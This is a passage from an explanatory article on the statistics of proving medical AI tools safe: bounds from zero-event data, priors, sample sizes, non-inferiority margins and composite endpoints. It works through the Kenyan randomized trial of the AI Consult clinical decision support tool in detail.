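Safety stops are different from injuries, and this study was unlikely to detect an injury from a missed emergency. Clinic staff had already determined that none of the patients needed emergency care. The supervising physician spoke to each patient after the chat and could correct mistakes, and a doctor or nurse practitioner saw nearly all of them within five days. In one case the supervisor asked more questions to rule out an emergency, and in another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The researchers chose the study's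 size for feasibility, and these precautions were sensible for a first study in a real clinic. But because of the precautions, the 3% does not apply to patients who use a chatbot alone.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) came closer to counting injuries, though it was a retrospective study. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which Kenyan clinicians had used the first version of AI Consult. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, and judged that the clinician had fully or partly adopted the advice in 67 of those. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been harmed as a result.

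If those reviews would have caught every injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 1 in 490 consultations. The denominator of 67 is more useful for the calculation in the previous section, because only patients whose clinician acted on the harmful advice could be injured by it. Zero injuries in 67 means up to about 4.5% of adopted harmful recommendations might injure someone. That is below the 10% assumed for a delayed emergency, but the figures are hard to compare because the reviewers considered 78 of the 115 recommendations only minor safety concerns.

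Clinicians at these clinics used the tool in 36,670 consultations over the three months. If the researchers had been able to follow all those patients and found no harm, the bound would have been about 1 in 12,000.

### Using what researchers already believe

The rule of three uses only the data from the study itself. A Bayesian analysis also uses what researchers knew beforehand. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rates they considered plausible, and updates it with the study's data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). As a prior, it is equivalent to having already seen *a* cases in *a* + *b* patients. If the study then finds *r* cases in *n* patients, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). When *a* is 1 and the study finds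 no cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(*n* + *b*).

Suppose researchers believe the running example and choose the prior Beta(1, 19,999), which is equivalent to one serious harm in 20,000 earlier consultations. They would then need only 40,000 consultations without harm, instead of 60,000, to get a bound of 1 in 20,000. But nobody observed the other 20,000 consultations, which represent a belief based on four assumed values.

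In a small study, the bound depends almost entirely on the prior. With a Beta(1, 19,999) prior, the bound is already about 1 in 6,700 before the first patient enrolls. Following a hundred patients without seeing an injury would barely change it, so a reader who saw only the final number might think it came from the study's data.

Researchers often try to avoid this problem with a prior that is meant to be neutral. Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives a bound of 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly neutral priors give very different bounds when the count is zero, some of them close to zero. They also consider all of these priors unrealistic because each assigns a 50% chance to the rate being above 50%.

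Winkler and colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan) caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. With this prior, the same 167 patients gave a bound of 0.11%, about 16 times lower.

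They argue that a cautious bound on a test's error rate can mislead people by making a patient's risk look smaller than it is. One of the three had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a program that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was set at the rule of three's upper bound, and 5.3% if it was set at the average from their Bayesian analysis.

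They advise stating honestly what is known and reporting the whole distribution rather than a worst case. This works well when a similar product has a long record, as the old contrast agent did. Medical AI has no comparable record for rare injuries, and a developer would probably start from a more optimistic prior than a regulator. Reporting the bound under both priors would at least show how much it depends on the patient data rather than the choice of prior.

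### Harms that also happen without the AI

A prior doesn't help researchers tell which injuries the AI caused. Hammad and colleagues imagine a drug that might cause liver failure and a trial in which 6,000 patients take it for six months, or 3,000 patient-years. If no one's liver fails, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure is 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. But if liver failure normally occurs once in 100,000 patient-years, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and still be consistent with the trial.

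When the background rate is higher, researchers can't expect to see zero events. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the researchers planned for 1,250 patients, the number they considered feasible within two years. Zero liver events would have given a bound of 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 even if the drug caused none, so they added a control group of similar size and a larger one from another period. A study counting unplanned hospital admissions has the same problem. At the background rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, 60,000 consultations would produce about 60 admissions even if the AI harmed nobody.

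## How many patients to show that AI changes the rate of harm

Researchers can't interpret a count of 60 admissions until they know how many to expect without the AI. The most reliable way to find out is to follow two groups over the same period, one whose care involves the AI and one whose care doesn't. The usual formula for the size of such a study is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

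Here p0 is the background rate and p1 is the rate with the AI, so p1 − p0 is the excess rate. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. For rare events it almost equals p.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are in units of standard errors, the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value. If the AI changes nothing, the measured difference will still exceed 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other in 5% of studies, which is the accepted risk of a false positive. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The denominator is squared because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so a study needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large.

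The formula requires few patients when the difference is large. The protocol for *The efficacy and safety of acupuncture for cerebral vasospasm after subarachnoid hemorrhage* calls for 39 patients per group, allowing for dropouts, to detect a fall in a complication from 38.9% to 10%. *Pharmacist-led remote follow-up service for non-metastatic breast cancer patients* used 1.645 instead of 1.96 because it tested for a change in one direction only. Researchers who want to know only whether an AI increases harm could do the same and need about a fifth fewer patients, but their risk of a false alarm would rise from 2.5% to 5%.

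### The same harm against different backgrounds

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult gives a realistic background rate for primary care. Agweyu and colleagues recorded death or hospitalization within 14 days in 17 patients treated without the tool and 14 treated with it, out of about 4,700 in each group. Those rates are 0.37% and 0.30%, so 0.35% is a reasonable round figure. The first two rows of the table use it. The third uses a narrow endpoint, meaning an event that rarely happens unless the AI causes it, such as a methotrexate overdose. (An endpoint is the event that a study counts.)

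| Background rate | Excess rate | Patients per group | Expected events without and with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 1 in 1,000 | 62,500 | 219 and 281 |
| 0.35% | 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 million | 19,250 and 19,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 94,000 | 1 and 10 |

The formula assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for a group with one expected event. Researchers should therefore check the third row with an exact test. If the AI has no effect and the groups are equal in size, each event is as likely to fall in one group as in the other. An 8-to-1 split is significant because a split at least that uneven happens by chance 3.9% of the time, but for a 7-to-1 split the probability is 7%, which is too high. With 94,000 patients per group, the exact test has about 79% power, and it reaches 80% at about 96,000, so the formula is close enough here.

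In the second and third rows the AI does the same amount of harm, yet the second study needs almost 60 times as many patients. If d is the excess rate, the formula for rare events reduces to:

n per group ≈ 7.84 × (2p0 + d) / d²

With almost no background events, the formula gives about 7.84/d, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many patients. When the background rate is much larger than the excess, the formula becomes about 15.7 × p0/d², and a harm ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many patients.

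In the running example, the AI seriously harms 1 patient in 20,000. Against a background rate of 0.35%, a study would need about 22 million patients per group to detect that harm. With a narrow endpoint and a background rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 220,000 per group. Even that is several times the 60,000 patients needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one recognizable case.

Researchers can use a narrow endpoint only if they know beforehand which harm to look for and can find it in patients' records. A study that counts only overdoses will also leave out every injury from a missed emergency.

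The first row is consistent with the Kenyan trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that, in simulations run afterwards, detecting modest differences in death and hospitalization required more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial. The table's figures are all minimums because they don't account for dropouts or similarities between patients of the same clinician.

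### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

Suppose a trial has 5,000 patients in each group, slightly more than the Kenyan trial, and the AI causes serious harm in 1 in 1,000 consultations. If the background rate of serious harm is 0.35%, the trial has about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference. If regulators treated "no significant difference" as proof of safety, this AI would pass 88% of the time, but only 20% of the time in a trial with 62,500 patients per group. A developer could therefore make a dangerous product more likely to pass by running a smaller study.

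*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, recommends confidence intervals instead, or tests built to show that an effect is too small to matter. If the same number of patients were admitted in both groups of the small trial, the estimated excess would be zero, but the 95% interval would run up to 2.3 per 1,000. The trial could not rule out an AI that seriously harms about 1 patient in 430.

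*Harm, benefit and costs associated with low-dose glucocorticoids*, the protocol for a trial of low-dose steroids in older people with rheumatoid arthritis, describes how the investigators would interpret a non-significant difference in harm. If each group had 400 patients and the steroid group had 3 percentage points more patients with adverse events, they would report that the data were compatible with a real increase of up to 6 points. Readers could then decide whether 6 points is tolerable.

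In the abstract of the Kenyan paper, Agweyu and colleagues call the AI's assistance "safe". In the discussion, they write that the trial was not powered to detect rare severe events and that the lack of a difference should not be taken as evidence of equal safety. The discussion is right, because the trial had no preset limit on harm to test its results against.

### Ruling out more than a stated amount of harm

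Before a non-inferiority trial starts, researchers choose a margin, which is the increase in the rate of harm that the study is designed to rule out. The AI passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. The AI is less likely to pass in a small study, because the interval is wide and will probably extend past the margin.

If the AI truly has no effect on the rate, the number of patients for a margin M is:

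n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p0(1 − p0) / M²

With a background rate of 0.35% and a margin of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 55,000 patients per group. The 1.96 now gives an AI whose excess rate is exactly at the margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives an AI that causes no excess harm an 80% chance of passing.

If the AI does change the rate, replace M in the formula with M − (p1 − p0), which is the distance between the AI's true excess rate and the margin.

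| True effect of the AI | Patients per group for a margin of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Prevents 1 serious event in 2,000 consultations | 23,000 |
| None | 55,000 |
| Causes 1 in 20,000 | 61,000 |
| Causes 1 in 2,000 | 234,000 |

The AI in the running example could therefore pass this trial fairly easily. The trial would rule out an excess of 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times the example's rate, but it would not show whether the AI harms 1 patient in 20,000 or none. Ruling out an excess of 1 in 20,000 would take about 22 million patients per group.

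### How researchers justify a margin

White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, define the margin as the smallest loss of benefit that would be unacceptable given the new treatment's other advantages, so anyone who proposes a margin has to name those advantages. Their example is OVIVA, a trial that compared antibiotic tablets with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on the intravenous drugs and would accept a failure rate below 10% with tablets, mainly because patients could leave the hospital sooner. With this margin of 5 percentage points, 400 patients per group were enough for 90% power.

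The advantage of medical AI might be faster access to advice, or advice for people who would otherwise get none. At a clinic with 20,000 consultations a year, a margin of 1 in 1,000 means tolerating up to 20 additional deaths or hospitalizations a year. That is hard to defend if the benefit is convenience, and easier if the patients have no other source of care. In the second case, the comparison group should also be people without care.

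A margin of 1 in 1,000 is very strict compared with those in other trials. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found 58 trials that set the margin as a difference in percentages. The median was 8 percentage points and the smallest was 0.5, five times the 0.1 points considered here. Usual margins are therefore little help in choosing one for rare serious harm, and a developer who cites them could end up with a margin larger than the whole background rate.

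Researchers also have to decide whether the margin is an absolute difference or a ratio. The choice can change a trial's conclusion, as White and colleagues show with invented results for a trial like OVIVA, in which treatment fails in 24 of 400 patients on tablets and 20 of 400 on intravenous drugs. A margin of 5 percentage points and a ratio margin of 2 both allow the failure rate to rise from 5% to 10%. The difference is 1 percentage point, with an interval from −2.2 to 4.2, which stays below the 5-point margin. The ratio is 1.20, but its interval runs from 0.67 to 2.14, which extends past 2, so the tablets would be judged non-inferior only on the absolute difference. The trial would need 832 patients per group instead of 400 to have the same power with the ratio.

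The choice between an absolute margin and a ratio matters more when the background rate differs from the planned rate. At a background rate of 0.35%, an excess of 1 in 1,000 is a ratio of about 1.29. Suppose the AI's users are healthier than the Kenyan patients and their background rate is 0.1%. The absolute margin would then allow serious events to double, and the study would need about 16,000 patients per group. A ratio of 1.29 would still limit the relative increase to 29%, but the study would need about 250,000 patients per group.

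This happened in OVIVA. Partway through the trial, the overall failure rate was about 12.5% instead of the expected 5%, so the investigators widened the margin from 5 to 7.5 percentage points with the agreement of the trial's oversight and ethics committees. White and colleagues accept such changes if the decision is based on the failure rate in the control group or in both groups combined, and never on the estimated difference between the groups. They advise writing the procedure into the protocol, because investigators could otherwise pick whatever margin their product meets.

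A trial in general practice shows how easily the two can get mixed up. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* tested a program to reduce antibiotic prescribing for coughs, with hospital admission as a safety outcome. The researchers calculated that they needed 155 practices per group, with about 750 children each, to rule out a rise from 1 admission per 100 children to 2, a ratio of 2. But their stated criterion for non-inferiority was a ratio whose upper limit was no higher than 1.01, which allows a rise of only 1% of the background rate. The calculation doesn't show that the study was large enough for that criterion.

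Non-inferiority trials have another weakness. White and colleagues warn that when patients don't keep to their assigned treatment, the groups become more alike and the new treatment is more likely to pass. Suppose an AI causes 1.5 serious harms per 1,000 consultations when clinicians use it, but half of them ignore it. The excess in the AI group is then 0.75 per 1,000, which is below the margin. Patients in the comparison group who ask a chatbot at home also make the groups more alike.

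### A medical AI trial that met its margin

Non-inferiority trials of this size are possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each image and helped them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that was diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. As in a missed emergency, the patient has been wrongly reassured.

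The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed narrowly because the upper limit, an 18% increase, was just below the 20% margin. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, close to the 55,000 calculated above for a different margin and background rate.

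The AI met the margin because it did better than the radiologists alone. If both true rates had been 1.76 per 1,000, a trial of this size would have had only about a 24% chance of meeting the margin, and an 80% chance would have required about 270,000 women per group. So 100,000 patients may not be enough for a developer who expects an AI to be only as safe as current care. Screening is also easier to study than a chatbot, because every woman in the trial had an appointment and the researchers knew which disease to look for.

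### What a composite endpoint gains and loses

Researchers often deal with rare events by counting several kinds together, such as death, hospitalization and return visits. Such a composite endpoint produces more events from the same number of patients, but the extra events help only if the AI affects them too.

When the background is much larger than the excess, the number of patients depends on p0/d². If a broader endpoint has four times the background rate, the excess must more than double for the study to be smaller. In Kenya the main endpoint was treatment failure, which included deaths, unplanned transfers to emergency care, return visits for unresolved symptoms, and errors such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in about 2% of patients, nearly six times the rate of death or hospitalization. If an AI caused serious harm in 1 in 1,000 consultations and had no other effect, detecting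 that harm would take about 315,000 patients per group using treatment failure, compared with 62,500 using death or hospitalization. To make up for the larger background, the AI would have to cause about 2.4 treatment failures per 1,000 consultations.

The choice can also change which harm the study measures. Long-acting beta-agonists are inhaled drugs that keep the airways open in people with asthma, and an earlier trial had found more deaths among patients who took one. The US Food and Drug Administration then required four manufacturers to test whether adding such a drug to an inhaled steroid was safe. In *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting beta2-Agonists*, Busse, Bateman and colleagues pooled the four trials, which included 36,010 patients. Only four of them died of asthma or needed a breathing tube, too few for a useful comparison.

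With hospitalization added, 227 patients had a serious event, 119 on the combination and 108 on the steroid alone. The ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.43. This result is almost entirely about hospitalization, because 223 of the 227 patients were hospitalized but neither needed a breathing tube nor died. Both asthma deaths were in the combination group, but two deaths are far too few to blame on the drug, since chance would put both in that group a quarter of the time. The trials were prompted by a question about deaths, which couldn't be answered from the composite.

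The combination also prevented ordinary asthma attacks. Busse and colleagues found that 9.8% of patients on it had at least one attack, compared with 11.7% on the steroid alone. Some attacks lead to hospitalization, so preventing them could offset a few severe reactions caused by the drug and keep total hospitalizations from rising. The trials don't show that this happened, but nobody could have detected it from the total.

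Medical AI may well have the same mixture of effects. Suppose that 350 in every 100,000 patients would die or be hospitalized without the AI. The AI prevents 40 of those events by improving routine treatment, but causes 10 others by missing emergencies. Researchers would count 320 events and conclude, correctly, that the AI reduces the total. But the composite gives each event the same weight, and many people would reject the AI if the 40 were short hospital stays and the 10 were deaths.

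A health service deciding whether to use this AI needs to know the net effect. The developer also needs to know about the 10 emergencies, because it may be possible to prevent them without losing the benefit. Researchers should report each component separately, although each count will be smaller and its confidence interval wider. Deaths will usually be too rare to compare.

### Does a reward model's low score predict harm?

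Using the reward model's scores as a warning system, or even as a measure of safety, could save a developer some of this work, but it would first require another study of rare events. That study would compare the scores with what happened to patients, to check whether the answers with low scores are the ones that injure them.

The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a consultation in which the advice led to serious harm scores lower than one in which it didn't, when both are chosen at random. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every consultation in which the advice led to serious harm scores below all the others.

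When harms are rare, the precision of the AUC depends almost entirely on the number of harmed patients. If the true AUC is 0.75 and a study has h harmed patients and many unharmed ones, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.56/√h.

| Harmed patients | Approximate 95% interval around 0.75 | Consultations at 1 harm in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.18 | 200,000 |
| 100 | ±0.06 | 2 million |
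| 200 | ±0.04 | 4 million |

With 10 harmed patients, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.93, so the score could be nearly useless or excellent. The approximation is rough with so few cases. If the study records only 70% of the harms, recording 100 cases would take almost 3 million consultations.

Adding more unharmed patients barely narrows the interval. With 100 harmed patients and 1,000 unharmed ones, it is ±0.057, and scoring the other two million consultations would only narrow it to ±0.056. Developers could therefore save on computing by scoring only a sample of the unharmed patients, but they would still have to find the 100 harmed ones.

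Statisticians who study prediction models recommend similar numbers of events. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples from a large patient dataset to test how well studies of different sizes measured six models' performance. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion of more than 250 events to detect small but important differences, which would take 5 million consultations in the running example.

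Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how its predictions are distributed. They advise researchers to choose how narrow an interval they need and calculate the sample size from that. In one of their examples, a test on 8,239 patients admitted with covid-19 gave a model that predicts deterioration an AUC of 0.77, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.78. That precision was possible because about 43% of such patients deteriorated. If serious harm occurred in 1 in 20,000 consultations, a sample of 8,239 would probably include no harmed patients, so the AUC could not be calculated.

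In their earlier review of 1,469 consultations, Agweyu and colleagues reported 115 potentially harmful recommendations and no injuries. With these data, AI Consult's developers could measure how well a score predicts physicians' judgments of harm, to within about 0.05, but not whether it predicts injury.

If the outcome were any hospital admission, a study would need only about 28,000 consultations to observe 100 events. But if the background rate is 0.35% and the AI causes one extra admission per 20,000 consultations, only 1.4% of the admissions are due to the AI. Suppose the score has an AUC of 0.75 for the admissions that the AI caused and is unrelated to the rest. Its AUC for all admissions would then be about 0.504, which no realistic study could distinguish from 0.5. A higher AUC wouldn't prove much either, because answers to very sick patients may get lower scores when their cases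 are difficult, and these patients are more likely to be admitted whatever the AI tells them.

A score with an AUC of 0.75 would make a weak warning system, even if that AUC were well established. Suppose the developer sends the lowest-scoring 5% of answers to a clinician before the patient sees them, and that scores follow bell curves of the same width for harmful and harmless consultations. In a million consultations, the clinician would read 50,000 answers and have a chance to prevent about 12 of the 50 serious harms.

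## A worked case: the Kenyan trial of AI Consult

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult recorded what happened to real patients, so we can compare its plan with its results. PATH (2025), the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, announced that it would recruit 9,000 people. According to PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the researchers wanted to know whether the tool could reduce the number of patients who come back with unresolved problems or need emergency care. They designed the trial to find a benefit, so its evidence about harm is a by-product.

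### How the trial worked

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial's patients saw clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who used the tool for one patient might apply its advice to a later patient who was meant to be treated without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025.

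In the AI group, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checked the notes as the officer typed them. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a more recent visit, in which an officer named Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed that he had a heart defect.

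Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and tried again every day if nobody answered. Neither the assistants nor the patients knew which officers had the AI. When a patient reported a problem, two members of a panel of six family physicians independently judged whether it was a treatment failure. The physicians read summaries that didn't mention the patient's group, and couldn't see the AI's advice. If the two still disagreed after discussing the case, a third decided.

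A baby sent home with an undetected heart defect could easily stay well for 14 days, and the callers would have nothing to record. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, so its results don't cover obvious emergencies.

### Why the plan called for 9,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, with 80% power. The formula in the previous section gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in total. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the total to 6,900, and a loss of 10% of patients during follow-up, which raises it to about 7,700.

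The researchers aimed for 9,000 patients and didn't explain the other 1,300 in the paper. They may have used a continuity correction, which accounts for events coming in whole numbers and would raise the total to about 8,400. They may then have rounded up to 100 officers with 90 patients each.

Researchers need the design effect because patients of the same officer resemble one another. They depend on the same person's skills and habits, so each additional patient of that officer adds less information than a patient of someone else. *STRAT-NUDGE cluster randomized trial*, the planning notes for another trial, gives the usual formula:

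design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between officers. It is 0 if all officers have the same underlying failure rate, and 1 if treatment fails for every patient of some officers and no patient of the others.

With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 means that ρ is 0.5/89, or about 0.0056. For an event that affects 2% of patients, even a ρ this small implies that officers' failure rates have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so rates of 1% and 3% would both be ordinary. The other trial's planners assumed a ρ of 0.20, which would give a design effect of nearly 19 with 90 patients per officer.

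The design effect also grows with the number of patients per officer. If the same 100 officers had each treated 900 patients, the design effect would have been about 6. Those 90,000 patients would have been worth 15,000 independent ones, compared with 6,000 for the original 9,000. A much larger trial therefore needs more officers as well as more patients.

Clustering matters less for rare events. If officers' rates of death or hospitalization vary by the same proportion as their rates of treatment failure, ρ is about 0.001 for an event that affects 0.35% of patients, and the design effect with 90 patients per officer is about 1.1.

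### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, the odds of failure with the AI divided by the odds without it. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates, so failures were about 8% more common with the AI.

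But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the trial's main result was an odds ratio of 0.77, which suggests about 23% fewer failures with the AI. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight increase in failures.

Press coverage could leave readers with either impression. The University of Birmingham gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0% in its press release, while NPR reports a 23% decrease. Both say the difference was not significant.

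The likely explanation is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers kept the number of officers in each group nearly equal overall, but not always within each clinic. The analysis included 1,088 patients from the AI group and 401 from the control group at the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 90 and 585 at the Pipeline clinic. If treatment failed more often at the clinics with many AI patients, the AI group would have more failures even if the tool helped at every clinic.

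An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with the AI | Failures without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 42 of 1,400 (3%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 14 of 1,400 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |

The AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. A few officers with many patients and high failure rates could produce the same reversal.

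The adjusted result is more informative because it relies mainly on comparisons between officers at the same clinic, but it depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues don't report how many failures each clinic had, so readers can't check the explanation directly. The model also pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the fact that 14 of the 16 estimates favored the AI is weaker support than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

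Even if AI Consult prevents 23% of treatment failures, a trial of this size had only about a 27% chance of finding a significant difference, assuming the planned design effect. The chance was this low mainly because the plan assumed the tool would halve the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame an event rate that was lower than they expected, but they had planned for 2% in the control group, and the actual rate was 2.0%.

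### Deaths and hospital admissions

The researchers recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths, for a total of 33 serious adverse events. The reported number of patients who died or were hospitalized is 31, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the group without it. This number may be lower because some patients had two events or were not part of the analysis.

The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval was much wider, from 0.30 to 1.94. The AI might have done anything from preventing 70% of these events to nearly doubling them. At the control group's rate of 0.37%, the upper end corresponds to about 3.4 additional deaths or hospitalizations per 1,000 patients, or one for every 290 patients.

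If the AI had doubled a 0.35% background rate of death and hospitalization, the trial would have had about a 65% chance of detecting the increase, assuming patients were independent. With a design effect of 1.5 to account for clustering, the chance falls to about 50%. The true figure is probably nearer 60%, since clustering has less effect on rare events, which leaves about a 40% chance that the trial would have found no significant increase.

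At the running example's rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of serious harms among the 4,693 patients in the AI group is 0.23, and the chance of at least one is about 21%.

### The patients nobody could reach

The callers lost touch with 90 patients, fewer than 1%, although the plan had allowed for 10%. Of those patients, 61 were in the AI group and 29 in the control group. If patients were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 1,000 trials.

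The uneven spread across clinics may be the reason, because patients at some clinics may be harder to reach by telephone. But an AI that harmed patients could produce the same pattern, since death or severe illness can also keep patients from answering the phone.

The 90 missing patients are few compared with the 9,347 in the analysis, but nearly three times as many as the 31 who died or went to the hospital. If one in ten of the missing patients in each group had a serious event, the totals would be 20 in each group instead of 14 with the AI and 17 in the control group. The trial would show a significant increase with the AI only if about 18 of the 61 missing AI patients had a serious event and none of the 29 missing control patients did. That is very unlikely, so including the missing patients probably wouldn't reveal a large effect, but they could easily include the only case of a rare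 harm.

The analysis also left out 560 patients who saw more than one officer. In 306 of these cases, the officers came from different groups, so the patient could not be clearly assigned to either. Some patients see a second officer because of a shift change, but those who come back for a review may be sicker than average. A configuration error also gave some control officers temporary access to AI Consult, which affected 45 consultations. Such access makes the groups more alike, which can hide harm as well as benefit.

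### Could the panel tell which harms the AI caused?

Unlike the comparison between 14 and 17 patients, the trial's other safety result depends on judgments about cause. A study physician and the principal investigator first reviewed each serious event. The independent panel then decided whether the AI had caused it, and found no case where it had.

By the rule of three, zero cases among 4,693 patients gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,560 for serious harm caused by the AI. This bound is much lower than the 1 in 290 from the comparison, but it holds only if the panel would have recognized every harm the AI caused. The table shows how the bound changes if the panel would have recognized only some of them.

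| Share of AI-caused harms that the panel would recognize | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,560 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 780 |
| 20% | 1 in 310 |

If the panel would recognize only a fifth of the harms, its finding adds almost nothing to the simple comparison.

Missed emergencies, like that of the asthma patient described earlier, are the hardest harms to attribute. Suppose the AI shows a green signal for a child with early meningitis, and the officer sends the child home. To blame the AI, the panel would have to conclude that the officer would have examined the child more carefully without the green signal. Officers in the control group also miss diagnoses, so the panel can't tell from the mistake alone whether the AI contributed to it.

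Blinding is also difficult. Physicians can't judge whether the AI's advice contributed to a harm unless they know that an officer used it, but knowing this may make them too quick to blame or excuse the AI. Agweyu and colleagues kept the AI's output from the panel when it classified treatment failures, but they don't report whether the panel saw that output when it judged the causes of serious events, or how often its members agreed about those causes.

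Researchers could estimate how many harms a panel recognizes by including invented records in which the AI's advice led to an injury. Without such a check, 1 in 1,560 is a best-case limit for the trial.

### What the panel thought of the advice and the notes

The panel also reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 consultations with a red alert, which signals a critical concern. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424 and neutral in 40. In the other 42 (4.2%), it considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 where it rated the advice "unsafe and inappropriate" without qualification.

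Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. Because the panel had rated most of the advice safe, many officers probably ignored suggestions that would have helped, which would limit the tool's benefit. Ignoring advice would also protect some patients from bad recommendations. If officers treated unsafe advice like the rest, they followed about 32 of the 42 unsafe recommendations at least in part.

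A review of red alerts can't detect emergencies that the AI missed, because the officer would have seen a green or yellow signal and the consultation would not be in the sample. The 4.2% therefore mainly measures bad advice given when the AI had already flagged a problem.

It is also hard to compare with the 7.8% of consultations in which Agweyu and colleagues found harmful recommendations from the tool's first version, because that earlier review covered consultations in general. In 8.0% of consultations, the tool had fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes.

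The panel rated the notes from 2,000 consultations drawn from both groups. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. All three intervals were well above 1. The result fits *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits at the same clinics.

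The trial found much less change in what officers did for patients. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received the right antibiotic treatment, which includes no antibiotic when none was needed. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked with the AI and 5.5% of those checked without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients, so the trial could have missed a real improvement.

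The notes may have improved partly because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the patient's record, which would make a note more complete without necessarily changing the care. Copied text might also have revealed to the panel which notes came from the AI group.

### How much safety the trial established

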